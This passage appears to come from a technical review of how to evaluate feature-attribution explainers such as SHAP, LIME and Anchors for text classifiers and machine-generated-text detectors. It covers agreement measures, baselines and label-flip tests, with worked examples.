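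*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) provides opposing evidence, measuring how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lose when the text is damaged. SST contains film reviews, e-SNLI contains sentence pairs, and MultiRC contains reading comprehension questions.

| Change to the text | SST (about 20 tokens) | e-SNLI (about 24) | MultiRC (about 299) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
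| One word replaced by BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half the words deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Accuracy is at most 1.3 points higher when a single word is replaced fluently than when it is deleted. The losses in the bottom row are harder to interpret because they combine missing evidence with unfamiliar text. Even a careful human would misjudge more reviews with half the words gone, and Pham and colleagues give no figure for BERT replacing half the words. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the label the same.

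These results are compatible with the masking experiments. Changing one word in a 20-word text alters 5% of it, while changing two words in a 12-word text alters 17%. A text's embedding can also change a lot while its label stays the same.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from a text. When they filled the gaps with BERT and averaged the classifier's output over the fills, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best alternative, which was either a mask token or hiding the words from the classifier's attention. They treat low accuracy as a sign of unfamiliar text, but a fluent fill isn't necessarily neutral and can also lower accuracy by introducing false evidence. If BERT replaces "wonderful" with "dreadful", for example, the classifier should change its answer. According to the paper's supplement, the other methods also got a majority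 vote over ten random selections of words per text, while the BERT fills got a single selection because they took so long to compute. The result is therefore weak evidence that fluent text is less familiar to the classifier.

### When a generator is worth its cost

In the same experiments, BERT fills were over ten times slower than the other replacements. That slowdown applies when the generator writes every text the classifier runs on, but a continuity test needs far fewer generated texts. In the detector study, explaining a document's five variants with LIME took up to 5,000 classifier runs, while writing them took only five short fills. At that ratio, a small generator adds almost nothing to the running time, so it is a sensible default for writing the edited documents.

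The cost of running the generator matters more when it also writes the variants the explainer uses. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, which does so little damage to texts of 20 tokens or more that a generator is hard to justify. LIME removes about half the words on average, so replacing them with fluent text can help more.

When a test deletes more than one word but less than half the document, the tester can measure the effect by deleting the same number of random words from a few hundred labelled documents and comparing the classifier's accuracy before and after. If accuracy falls by only one or two percentage points, deletion is probably good enough.

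This rule doesn't hold for classifiers that judge the form of a text, such as detectors of machine-generated text or ungrammatical sentences, where even a one-word edit should be fluent. A generator is also worth using when the classifier is an instruction-tuned model with no further training, because mask tokens and deletions pushed texts far beyond the limit for Gemma-2b.

### Fluent text and familiar text

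A text can be familiar to a classifier without being fluent. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) made masked text familiar by leaving half of the texts in each training batch intact and masking a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce the classifiers' performance on ordinary text. Without the masked examples, the classifiers did worse on fully masked text than they would have by always guessing the most common label. With them, masked text was consistent with the training conditions in nearly all cases, according to a statistical test of the classifiers' internal values. A classifier trained this way can therefore handle text like "The [blank] is [blank], but the [blank] is wonderful", even though its perplexity would be high.

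Hase and colleagues trained classifiers in a similar way, which lowered their accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. This approach removes the need for a generator, but only for people who train the classifier themselves. Retraining a copy of a deployed detector would produce explanations of the copy rather than of the deployed detector.

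Fluent text can also mislead a classifier. Formal essays by people are easy for a language model to predict, so a detector may classify them as machine-written. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, tested a detector based on the language model ELECTRA. The median probability it gave of machine authorship was 99.5% for formal student essays and 10.5% for text that a language model had written at a high temperature.

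Smirnov also checked whether an outside model's perplexity captures what such a detector responds to. On text from generators absent from its training data, the detector scored 0.85 at telling human and machine text apart, where 0.5 is chance. Matching the human and machine texts on perplexity lowered the score only to 0.83, but matching them on how typical they were in the detector's internal representation lowered it to 0.58. An edit can therefore pass a perplexity limit and still be very different in the detector's representation.

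Improving a text can change a detector's output as much as damaging it. When Smirnov corrected the grammar of essays by non-native speakers without changing their content, the probability of machine authorship rose by 0.15 to 0.21. A generator that tidies up a clumsy sentence while filling a gap may have the same effect. For detectors, a limit on perplexity should therefore reject edits that make the text much smoother as well as those that make it much rougher. If the detector returns a probability, limiting the change in that probability is a more direct safeguard.

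## Scoring explanations when the label is kept

After an edit passes these checks, the tester has two documents with the same predicted label and a list of importance scores for each. A continuity score measures how well the two lists agree.

### Lining up the two lists

If T5 replaces "plot" with "love story" in "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful.", every later token moves one place to the right. The tenth token is then "wonderful" in the original and "is" in the variant, so a program that compared the scores position by position would find a large change even if every token had kept its score. When a fill of $m$ tokens replaces the single token at position $g$, a token at position $i$ stays there if $i<g$ and moves to $i+m-1$ if $i>g$. Matching words by spelling is riskier, because "the" and "is" both occur twice in this review. When a chat model has rewritten the text more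 freely, the tester can compute the smallest edit distance between the two texts, then trace back through the distance table to pair the words that the edits left unchanged.

Schoenegger and colleagues compare scores only for the words that the original and the variant share. "Plot" has no score in the variant and "love story" has none in the original, so filling in zeros would count the edit itself as a change in the explanation. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting synonyms, such as "vomit" and "puked", as a partial match. This keeps more of the explanation in the comparison, which helps when the edit has replaced the explanation's top word, but it makes little sense when T5 writes an unrelated word or a whole phrase.

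### Four scores, and a case where they disagree

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of shared word $i$ in the original and the variant, with $n$ shared words in all. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages of the two lists. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within each word with the disagreement that chance would produce. For numerical scores,

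$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},\qquad D_o=\frac1n\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2,\qquad D_e=\frac{1}{2n(2n-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}(v_p-v_q)^2,$$

where $v_1,\dots,v_{2n}$ are all the scores from both lists pooled together. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. With more than two explanations, $D_o$ averages over all pairs of them.

The other two scores use only the top of each list. If $A_5$ and $B_5$ are the sets of the five highest-scoring words, their overlap is

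$$\frac{|A_5\cap B_5|}{|A_5\cup B_5|},$$

so two lists with four of their top five words in common score 4/6, or 0.67. The flip rate is the share of $N$ document pairs in which the top word changes:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[\mathrm{top}(x_j)\neq \mathrm{top}(\tilde x_j)].$$

Suppose a tester replaces "plot" in "Thin plot, but the acting is wonderful" in two different ways, which leaves six shared words.

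| Word | Original | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| but | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| acting | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| is | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| wonderful | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

For both variants $D_e$ is 0.06. In variant A, $D_o$ is 0.005/6, or 0.0008, so alpha is 0.99. In variant B, $D_o$ is 0.275/6, or 0.046, so alpha is 0.24. Judged by the top word alone, variant B would look more stable, because its top word stays the same while variant A's changes. Alpha is more sensible here. "Acting" and "wonderful" were nearly tied in the original, so their swap in variant A hardly matters. In variant B, "thin" changes from counting against the positive label to being its second-strongest support. The flip rate is still worth reporting when users will see only the top word.

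The Pearson correlations are 0.98 and 0.17, close to the alphas. The two measures diverge when an edit changes the size of the scores. If an edit doubled every score in the original column, the correlation would be 1 and alpha would be 0.76. SHAP scores grow like this when an edit makes the classifier more confident, so Pearson is the better choice for a tester who cares only about relative importance. The top-five overlap is 1 for variant A and 0.67 for variant B, but 0.67 is the lowest possible value with six words, so this measure is informative only for longer documents.

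Burger and colleagues show how much can depend on this choice. In a patient's description of heartburn, they changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and "heartburn" remained LIME's top word. Nine measures scored the agreement between the two explanations anywhere from 0.10 to 0.90. The lowest score came from a measure that they call Kendall's tau, although their formula counts the ranks at which the two lists contain different words. If one word rises from the bottom of a list to the top, every other word moves down a rank and nothing matches any more. (The usual Kendall measure counts pairs of words whose order is reversed, and is much less drastic.)

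They also searched for edits to short tweets that would push the agreement below 50%. The search succeeded for every tweet under their Kendall measure, for 88% under plain set overlap, and for only 7% under one version of rank-biased overlap. That version compares the top word, the top two, the top three and so on, giving each comparison less weight than the one before. A claim that LIME is unstable therefore means little without the measure used to test it.

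### SHAP, LIME and Anchors on three detectors

In the detector study, Schoenegger and colleagues used alpha to compare six explanations for each document, one for the original and one for each of the five T5 variants. For Anchors, they gave each word in the rule a 1 and every other word a 0. As a baseline, they computed alpha for explanations made of random numbers.

| Explainer | Guo and colleagues | Solaiman and colleagues | DetectGPT | Mean |
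|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.896 | 0.812 | 0.081 | 0.596 |
| LIME | 0.478 | 0.439 | 0.265 | 0.394 |
| Anchors | 0.367 | 0.135 | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Random scores | −0.137 | −0.137 | −0.144 | −0.139 |

SHAP is far ahead on the first two detectors but last of the three explainers on DetectGPT. Schoenegger and colleagues also ran SHAP five times on each unchanged document, and its alpha was 1.000 on the first two detectors and 0.084 on DetectGPT, so the edits don't explain its poor result there. SHAP's Partition Explainer makes no random choices, so all the variation between those runs came from DetectGPT, which generates new rewritten copies of the document on every run. If removing a word changes the detector's output by less than a new set of copies does, that word's SHAP score is mostly noise.

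The mean of 0.596 therefore combines two very different situations. On the two deterministic detectors alone, SHAP averages 0.854, LIME 0.459 and Anchors 0.251. Raising the number of copies from five to DetectGPT's default of 100 would cut the noise by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20), but each run would take 6.4 seconds. At 500 runs per explanation, explaining all 305 documents and their variants would take one machine more than two months.

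LIME's random deletions and the sampling in approximate versions of SHAP make explanations vary even when the text is unchanged. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.16 between runs of a sampled Shapley explainer on the same texts, with 25 to 200 samples per explanation. A tester should therefore run the explainer several times on the unchanged document. If those explanations agree with each other no better than they agree with explanations of edited versions, the edit had no measurable effect.

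LIME's mean alpha is 0.136 for re-runs on the same document and 0.394 for edited documents, although an edit should not make explanations more alike. Something besides the edit must differ between the two experiments, perhaps the treatment of words outside LIME's top ten. Until someone finds the cause, comparing explainers within one experiment is safer than comparing LIME's figures across the two.

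The random baseline has an average alpha of −0.139, which is also slightly odd because independent random scores should average close to 0. The calculation seems to push all the values down a little, so the order of the explainers is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

Alpha also penalizes Anchors heavily for small differences between rules. If a document and its variant share 100 words and each has a three-word rule, alpha falls from 1 to 0.66 when the rules differ in one word, and to 0.32 when they differ in two. But a document can have several valid rules, and Anchors may return a different one each time without either being wrong. A fairer test would check whether the original's rule still reaches the required precision on the variant.

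### The worst edit instead of the average one

An average can hide a serious failure. If four variants have an agreement of 0.95 with the original and the fifth has 0.20, the mean is still 0.80. Some of the studies that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed therefore report the lowest agreement, but that value may simply come from the largest edit.

Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the text solves this. The idea comes from Lipschitz continuity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states as the condition that some finite $L$ satisfies

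$$\lVert\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, where $\phi(x)$ is the explanation of $x$. A small $L$ means that a small edit can never change the explanation much. Words can't be subtracted from each other, so the condition needs another measure of distance for text. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, define the ratio

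$$k(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{(1-r)/2}{(1-c)/2},$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two explanations and $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings. The maximum covers nearby texts with the same predicted label. A high $k$ means that a barely noticeable edit can overturn the explanation. Since each edit swaps one token for another, the two lists line up, and the correlation includes the replaced words.

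The first example is a sports report that begins "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak". The edit changed "week" to "playoffs" and "streak" to "steelers", along with some stray formatting characters. The classifier's probability for "Sports" fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the correlation between the explanations before and after the edit was only 0.02, so the explanation changed by (1 − 0.02)/2 = 0.49. The text changed by about 0.033, which gives a ratio of 0.49/0.033 = 14.9. A rival method turned the opening into "hoodwink at the zou: suis vs. the wave". Its correlation was 0.22, so the explanation changed by 0.39, but the text changed by about 0.115 and the ratio was only 3.4. The first edit changed the explanation somewhat more than the second, but its ratio is much higher mainly because it changed the text far less.

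The same label can rest on different reasons. "Playoffs" and "steelers" are both strong evidence for "Sports", so a faithful explanation should have moved some of its weight to them. This weakens the example, because part of the 14.9 may be correct behaviour.

Ivankay and colleagues measured the ratio for six types of classifier on five datasets. They tested attention and two gradient-based explainers, so the results don't cover LIME, SHAP or Anchors. For most of the 16 pairings of classifier and explainer on each dataset, edits from a masked language model produced higher ratios than edits from a fixed synonym list. The ratios were 30% to 50% higher when text distance was measured by sentence embeddings, and 50% to 150% higher when it was measured by the relative increase in perplexity. The language model's edits changed the explanations more and the text less, so a tester who relies on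 a synonym list will tend to overestimate how stable an explainer is.

When the edits are very small, the ratio is sensitive to slight errors in the embedding model. For example, if the explanation changes by 0.49, the ratio is about 16 at a text distance of 0.03 and about 25 at 0.02. The perplexity version fails when the new word is more predictable than the old one, because the distance becomes negative. Since nobody can try every possible edit, the highest ratio found is only a lower limit on the true maximum. With five variants per document, as in the detector study, that limit would be rather loose.

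### Six classifiers and 64,800 edited texts

The classifier can also cause an unstable explanation. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the classifier and used the same explainer, leave-one-out, throughout. They tested two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, and four decoder models, which are autoregressive language models prompted to classify text. For each model, they took 200 texts from each of three datasets (SST-2, AG News and IMDb) and edited every text in 18 ways, for a total of 64,800 cases across the six models. The edits swapped or deleted characters, deleted or shuffled words, replaced words with synonyms, or translated the text into German and back.

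| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed, label kept | Top-five overlap | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% | 0.62 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% | 0.60 | 100.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% | 0.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% | 0.85 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% | 0.87 | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.89 | 98.5% |

On average, the top word changed in 47% of cases for the encoders and 12.5% for the decoders. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the cases in which the predicted label stayed the same, the rates hardly changed. This control could not have made much difference for the encoders, because they kept their label in nearly every case. That is surprising, since some edits removed a fifth of the words, and in *Double Trouble* even a single deletion lowered BERT's accuracy. A classifier that gave almost every text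 the same label would produce this pattern, and its importance scores would be little more than noise. Accuracy figures for the two encoders would show whether this is what happened.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as either encoder. Size probably matters, because the flip rate was 44% lower for the decoder with 70 billion parameters than for those with 7 or 8 billion. Testing whether architecture matters as well would require a small decoder or a large encoder.

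The type of edit made an even bigger difference than the model. For encoders, the top word changed in 83% of cases after word deletion and 69% after shuffling, but in only about 3% after synonym replacement or back-translation. For decoders, the corresponding rates were 20%, 22% and about 2%. At face value, these figures strongly support using meaning-preserving edits, since most of the instability appears only when the text is damaged.

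However, some of the gap may come from how the study counts flips. Its formula compares the top word's position in the two versions without aligning the texts. Suppose an explainer ranks the same word first both times, and that word is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-word text. Deleting one random word removes it or changes its position 53% of the time, and deleting four does so 84% of the time. Averaged over the study's three severities (5%, 10% and 20% of the words), a perfectly stable explainer would have a flip rate of 69% on 20-word texts and about 95% on 200-word texts. The encoders' 83% is between those two figures.

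If the program follows the formula, something else must explain the decoders' 20%, and it could be ties. A model that is almost certain of its label may give the same probability whichever word is missing. All the words then score zero, and the study's rule for ties picks the leftmost. The "top word" would be the first word both before and after the edit, so the explanation would look stable without being informative. Back-translation doesn't fit this account well, because it also moves words and yet rarely changed the result, so the program may differ from the printed formula. Even if the program compares the words themselves, up to 12% of the deletion cases must count as flips because the top word was among those deleted. Comparing only shared words, properly aligned, would have removed both problems.

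### Paraphrased film reviews

Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, tested SHAP on mild edits in which each word had a 20% chance of being replaced by a synonym. They compared explanations by the cosine similarity of their SHAP scores. For BERT on SST-2 test reviews, the average similarity fell from 0.1097 to 0.0945, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021). Across the study's two datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, it fell by 10% to 14% for BERT and by 9% to 10% for RoBERTa.

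These scores don't measure continuity, though, because Sakib and colleagues compared different reviews that share a label, first among the originals and then among the paraphrases, rather than each review with its own paraphrase. Two unrelated reviews have few words in common, which is probably why the similarities are so low even among the originals. The 14% drop in average similarity proves that the synonyms changed some of the SHAP scores, because identical scores would have given identical averages. But it doesn't show how far any single explanation moved, since it could come from slight changes in most explanations or large changes in a few. Matching each review with its paraphrase would allow a proper continuity test on the same data.

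### The explainer that always picks the first word

An explainer that always gives the first word a score of 1 and every other word 0 passes a continuity test without running the classifier. Its scores for the two versions are identical, so $D_o$ is 0, alpha and the Pearson correlation are both 1, the top word never changes, and the ratio of Ivankay and colleagues is 0, the best possible value. The only exception is an edit to the first word, which removes that word from the comparison. The remaining scores are then all 0, and alpha is undefined. With one random gap in a document of 100 words, this happens 1% of the time.

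Refining the agreement measure cannot fix this, because an explanation scores well on continuity by not changing. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a stability score that equals 1 whenever small changes to the input leave the explanation unchanged, so the first-word explainer would score 1 on it too. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly note that an explainer that finds the same concept in every input may be as continuous as possible but is unlikely to be correct.

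Real explainers can benefit from this to a lesser degree. One that usually favours the opening sentence, or always ranks adjectives above other words, will look more stable than one that follows the classifier closely. Alongside random scores, which show what an explainer gets when its explanations don't agree, a tester can include the first-word explainer as a second baseline to show how high an explainer can score while ignoring the classifier. SHAP's 0.896 on the detector by Guo and colleagues is close to that upper limit. The tester needs edits that should change the explanation to find out whether SHAP is tracking the detector or its explanations change little whatever the edit.

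## Scoring explanations when the label flips

When an edit flips the predicted label, the explanation should change in the right place. Suppose two documents differ only in their endings and get different labels. The change in the ending must have caused the flip, so the explanation for the edited document should assign the weight for the new label to the ending.

A looser test only checks whether the explanations differ at all. An online catalogue of evaluation measures by DFKI, a German AI research centre, includes one that counts how many distinct inputs get distinct explanations. Random scores would do perfectly on this measure, because two sets of random numbers almost never match. A useful test therefore has to check which parts of the text the explanations give weight to.

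### Comparing the new ending with the old ending and the opening

Schoenegger and colleagues compute two scores on the pairs they made by continuation. The original document $x$ consists of an opening $o$ and an ending $e$, and the edited document $\tilde x$ consists of the same opening and a new ending $\tilde e$. Let $\mu_x(s)$ be the average importance score of the words in passage $s$ when the explainer runs on $x$. All importance scores measure support for the new label, even in the original document, so evidence for the old label counts as negative.

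The score $c_{\text{inter}}$ compares the two endings. It is the share of $N$ pairs in which the new ending supports the new label more than the old ending did:

$$c_{\text{inter}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[\mu_{\tilde x_j}(\tilde e_j)>\mu_{x_j}(e_j)].$$

The score $c_{\text{intra}}$ uses only the edited document. It is the share of pairs in which the new ending supports the new label more than the opening does:

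$$c_{\text{intra}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\,[\mu_{\tilde x_j}(\tilde e_j)>\mu_{\tilde x_j}(o_j)].$$

In this example, changing the last two words of the ten-word review "The plot is thin, but the acting is truly wonderful" to "rather dreadful" flips the label to negative. The table gives invented scores toward the negative label for two explainers, A and B, that agree on the original review.

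| Word | Original | Edited, explainer A | Edited, explainer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| but | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| acting | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| the, plot, is, the, is | 0.00 each | 0.00 each | 0.00 each |
| truly / rather | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| wonderful / dreadful | −0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The old ending averages −0.25. With explainer A, the new ending averages 0.25 and the eight-word opening averages 0.025, so the pair counts as a success on both scores. With explainer B, the new ending averages 0.05 and the opening averages 0.075, so the pair counts as a success on $c_{\text{inter}}$ but a failure on $c_{\text{intra}}$.

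Success on $c_{\text{inter}}$ is easier here because the old ending supported the old label, so even a score of zero for the new ending would be higher. SHAP also has an advantage because, unlike with LIME and Anchors, the total of its scores must rise when a flip raises the probability of the new label. If the scores in the opening stay the same, the whole increase goes to the ending.

### SHAP leads, but not on every detector

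The three detectors supplied 731 pairs in total.

| Explainer | $c_{\text{inter}}$ | $c_{\text{intra}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.799 | 0.774 |
| LIME | 0.598 | 0.587 |
| Anchors | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| Random scores | 0.486 | 0.498 |

SHAP beats LIME by about 0.2 on both scores, far more than chance would produce with this many pairs. LIME's averages are also clearly above the random baseline, but its scores vary widely between detectors.

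The study's appendix gives separate results for each detector, but the two score column headings appear to be swapped. Weighted by the number of pairs, the column headed $c_{\text{intra}}$ averages 0.799 for SHAP, 0.597 for LIME and 0.511 for Anchors, which match the main table's values for $c_{\text{inter}}$. The other column averages 0.776, 0.587 and 0.290, which match the main table's values for $c_{\text{intra}}$. The table below corrects this and gives $c_{\text{inter}}$ first in each cell.

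| Detector and direction | Pairs | SHAP | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, human to machine | 9 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.22 |
| Guo, machine to human | 153 | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.01 |
| Solaiman, human to machine | 142 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.65 / 0.23 |
| Solaiman, machine to human | 148 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.05 |
| DetectGPT, human to machine | 80 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.39 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.71 |
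| DetectGPT, machine to human | 199 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.56 |

The first row is weak evidence because SHAP's perfect scores there come from only nine pairs. Nine successes out of nine are compatible with a true rate as low as 66%, and even random scores got 0.34 on $c_{\text{intra}}$ in that row instead of about 0.5.

On DetectGPT, SHAP is only slightly above chance, probably because of the same noise that made its continuity poor there.

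LIME's results on DetectGPT are worse than they look, because its comparison of the ending with the opening hardly depends on the label it is supposed to explain. When the label flipped from human to machine, the new ending supported "machine" more than the opening did in 74% of pairs. When it flipped from machine to human, the new ending supported "human" more in only 28% of pairs, so in up to 72% it still supported "machine" more. When both directions get equal weight, LIME gets 0.51 on both scores, which is chance level.

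### Why Anchors falls below chance

As in the continuity test, each word in an Anchors rule counts as 1 and every other word as 0, so a passage's average is the share of its words that are in the rule. A one-word rule succeeds on $c_{\text{intra}}$ only if its word is in the new ending. If the new ending makes up 30% of the document and the word's position is random, this happens 30% of the time. A two-word rule would succeed 51% of the time, because the new ending is the shorter passage and needs only one of the two words to have the higher average.

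The random baseline of 0.498 comes from explanations that score every word, so it is the wrong comparison for Anchors. A fairer baseline would put the same number of rule words as Anchors at random positions in each document. Anchors' 0.289 could be close to that baseline if most rules contain a single word.

Random placement doesn't easily explain the score of 0.01 (one or two successes in 153 pairs) on the detector by Guo and colleagues. Empty rules may partly explain it. Anchors can return an empty rule when the label stays the same in at least 75% of the variants with no words fixed, and two averages of zero count as a failure. A rule also needs only enough words to keep the label, so if one word in the opening is enough, the rule can leave out the ending without being wrong.

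### Should the scores in the opening stay the same?

The detector study grew out of Schoenegger's (2024) master's thesis, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, which measured how well the two explanations of a flipped pair agree on the shared opening. The thesis reports an alpha of 0.360 for SHAP, 0.079 for LIME and −0.362 for random scores. Schoenegger considers low agreement desirable here, but only up to a point, since an explanation that changed completely would not be faithful either. Nobody knows where that point is, so alpha cannot be used to rank the explainers.

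Alpha shows how much a flip changes the rest of the explanation. On the two deterministic detectors, SHAP's alpha is about 0.55 after a flip, compared with 0.854 after a one-gap edit that kept the label. Part of this drop comes from the calculation, because the random baseline also falls, from −0.137 to −0.362. When both results are rescaled so that the random baseline is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, SHAP's score drops from 0.87 to 0.67 and LIME's from 0.52 to 0.33.

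The thesis also partly explains why LIME's explanations agreed better across edited documents than across repeated runs on the same document. In the continuity experiment, the program reset the random number generator before every explanation, so LIME made nearly the same random deletions in two documents of equal length. This made its explanations look more stable than they were. A rewritten ending often changes the document's length and removes this effect, so LIME's drop after a flip may have little to do with the label.

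### When the opening and the ending work together

The reasoning behind both scores has a gap. The ending caused the difference between the two documents, but it may not support the new label by itself, because the opening may determine what the ending means.

Suppose an edit changes "not good" to "not bad" and the label flips to positive. The probabilities of the positive label from the earlier SHAP example still apply, including 0.7 for "not bad". If the probability is 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.2 for "not good", the exact SHAP scores toward the positive label are as follows.

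| Text | "not" | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| not good | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| not bad | 0.25 | −0.05 |

SHAP fails both tests here because the new ending has a lower SHAP value (−0.05) than both the old ending (0.10) and the opening (0.25). Yet the calculation is exact, and it describes the classifier correctly by SHAP's own rule. "Bad" is evidence against a positive label unless "not" comes before it, and SHAP averages over both cases.

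One number per word cannot express such a dependence. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, found the same limitation in explanations of models that answer questions about a text. In one example, a model correctly answered "yes" to a question about two films. Two explainers that score single words highlighted "documentary" in each film's description, which suggested that the model was comparing the descriptions. But the model still answered "yes" when Ye and colleagues replaced either or both of these words with "romance".

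They then measured whether an explanation of the original text could predict if such replacements would change the answer. In all three of their question-answering settings, explainers that score pairs of words predicted this better than those that score single words. Answering a question depends on matching its words with words in the text, so joint effects are probably more common there than in film reviews. Detectors of machine-generated text may be more like question answering in this respect, since coherence is a relation between words.

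A tester can check for joint effects by attaching the new ending to the openings of other documents that originally had the same label. If the label flips with most of them, the ending causes the flip by itself, and the explanation should give it the weight. If the label flips only with the ending's own opening, the pair has no clear right answer, and the tester should leave it out or report it separately. Ten openings per pair would take 7,310 detector runs for the whole study, fewer than the 10,000 LIME needs to explain ten documents for one of the two faster detectors.

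### An explainer that favours the last word

A more serious objection is that the edit is always at the end. An explainer could give the last word a score of 1 toward the predicted label and every other word 0. The last word is always part of the new ending, so this explainer would get 1.00 on $c_{\text{intra}}$, well above SHAP's 0.774. It would also get 1.00 on $c_{\text{inter}}$, because the score of 1 it gives the original's last word toward the old label counts as −1 toward the new one. Like the first-word explainer, it would score almost perfectly on continuity, and it would use the classifier only to look up the predicted label.

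Real explainers can have milder preferences of this kind. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that a preference for certain positions or words can come from the explainer, the type of model, or the random seed. It illustrates this with two gradient-based explainers, so it does not show whether SHAP or LIME favours late words.

The detector study provides some evidence that SHAP's lead isn't due only to word position. In its pointing game experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues joined random sentences from human-written and machine-written documents and ran the detectors on the mixtures. An explainer scored a hit if its top word came from a document whose true label matched the detector's prediction. The matching sentences could be anywhere, so a preference for late words would not have helped. SHAP's hit rate was 0.692, compared with 0.565 for random scores and 0.546 for LIME, and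 SHAP beat random scores on all three detectors. But a preference for late words could still account for part of SHAP's score of 0.774.

The most direct control uses failed edits, in which continuation generated a new ending that did not flip the label. A tester can run the explainer on some of these, matched to the successful edits by the length of the new ending, and compute how often the new ending gets a higher average score than the opening. A rate of 77% in the successful edits is good evidence that the explainer responds to the flip if the rate in the failed edits is 45%, but no evidence if it is 75%. The last-word explainer would score 100% on both sets, so the difference would be zero.

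This control still tests only endings. Testing whether an explainer can identify decisive words at the start or in the middle of a text requires flips made by infilling at random positions. Both scores work unchanged if $e$ and $\tilde e$ stand for the old and new words in the gap and $o$ for everything else. On these flips, the last-word explainer should do little better than chance.

### Measuring how much text must change

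Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use the other main design, in which each explainer chooses which words to mask, and a better ranking of words should flip the label with a smaller edit. An explainer gains no advantage by favoring late words, because rewriting the last words won't flip the label unless the classifier relies on them.

A program made each training example for the three generators (two sizes of Pythia, and GPT-J) by masking between 5% and 50% of a document's tokens at random, then writing out the masked text, the document's label, a marker and the original text, in that order. The generator learned to produce the original text from everything before it. This order lets a left-to-right model use the words on both sides of a gap, because it has read the whole masked text before it starts writing. Training lasted eight passes through the data, with new masks each time.

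The test itself has four steps.

1. Run the classifier on a text, and note the predicted label and the runner-up.
2. Have the explainer rank the tokens by how much they favour the predicted label over the runner-up.
3. Mask the top 10% and have the generator rewrite the text with the runner-up as its target label.
4. If the classifier's label doesn't flip, mask 20% and try again, then 30%, 40% and 50%. Record the share at which the label flipped, or 50% if it never did.

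The table gives the average share over 200 texts per dataset, and a lower share is better. The generator is the smaller Pythia model, and the classifiers are the fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2b.

| Ranking | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDb, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, instruction-tuned | IMDb, instruction-tuned | AG News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
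| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% | 41.4% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 45.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 43.4% | 45.7% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% | 44.8% | 45.4% | 44.9% |

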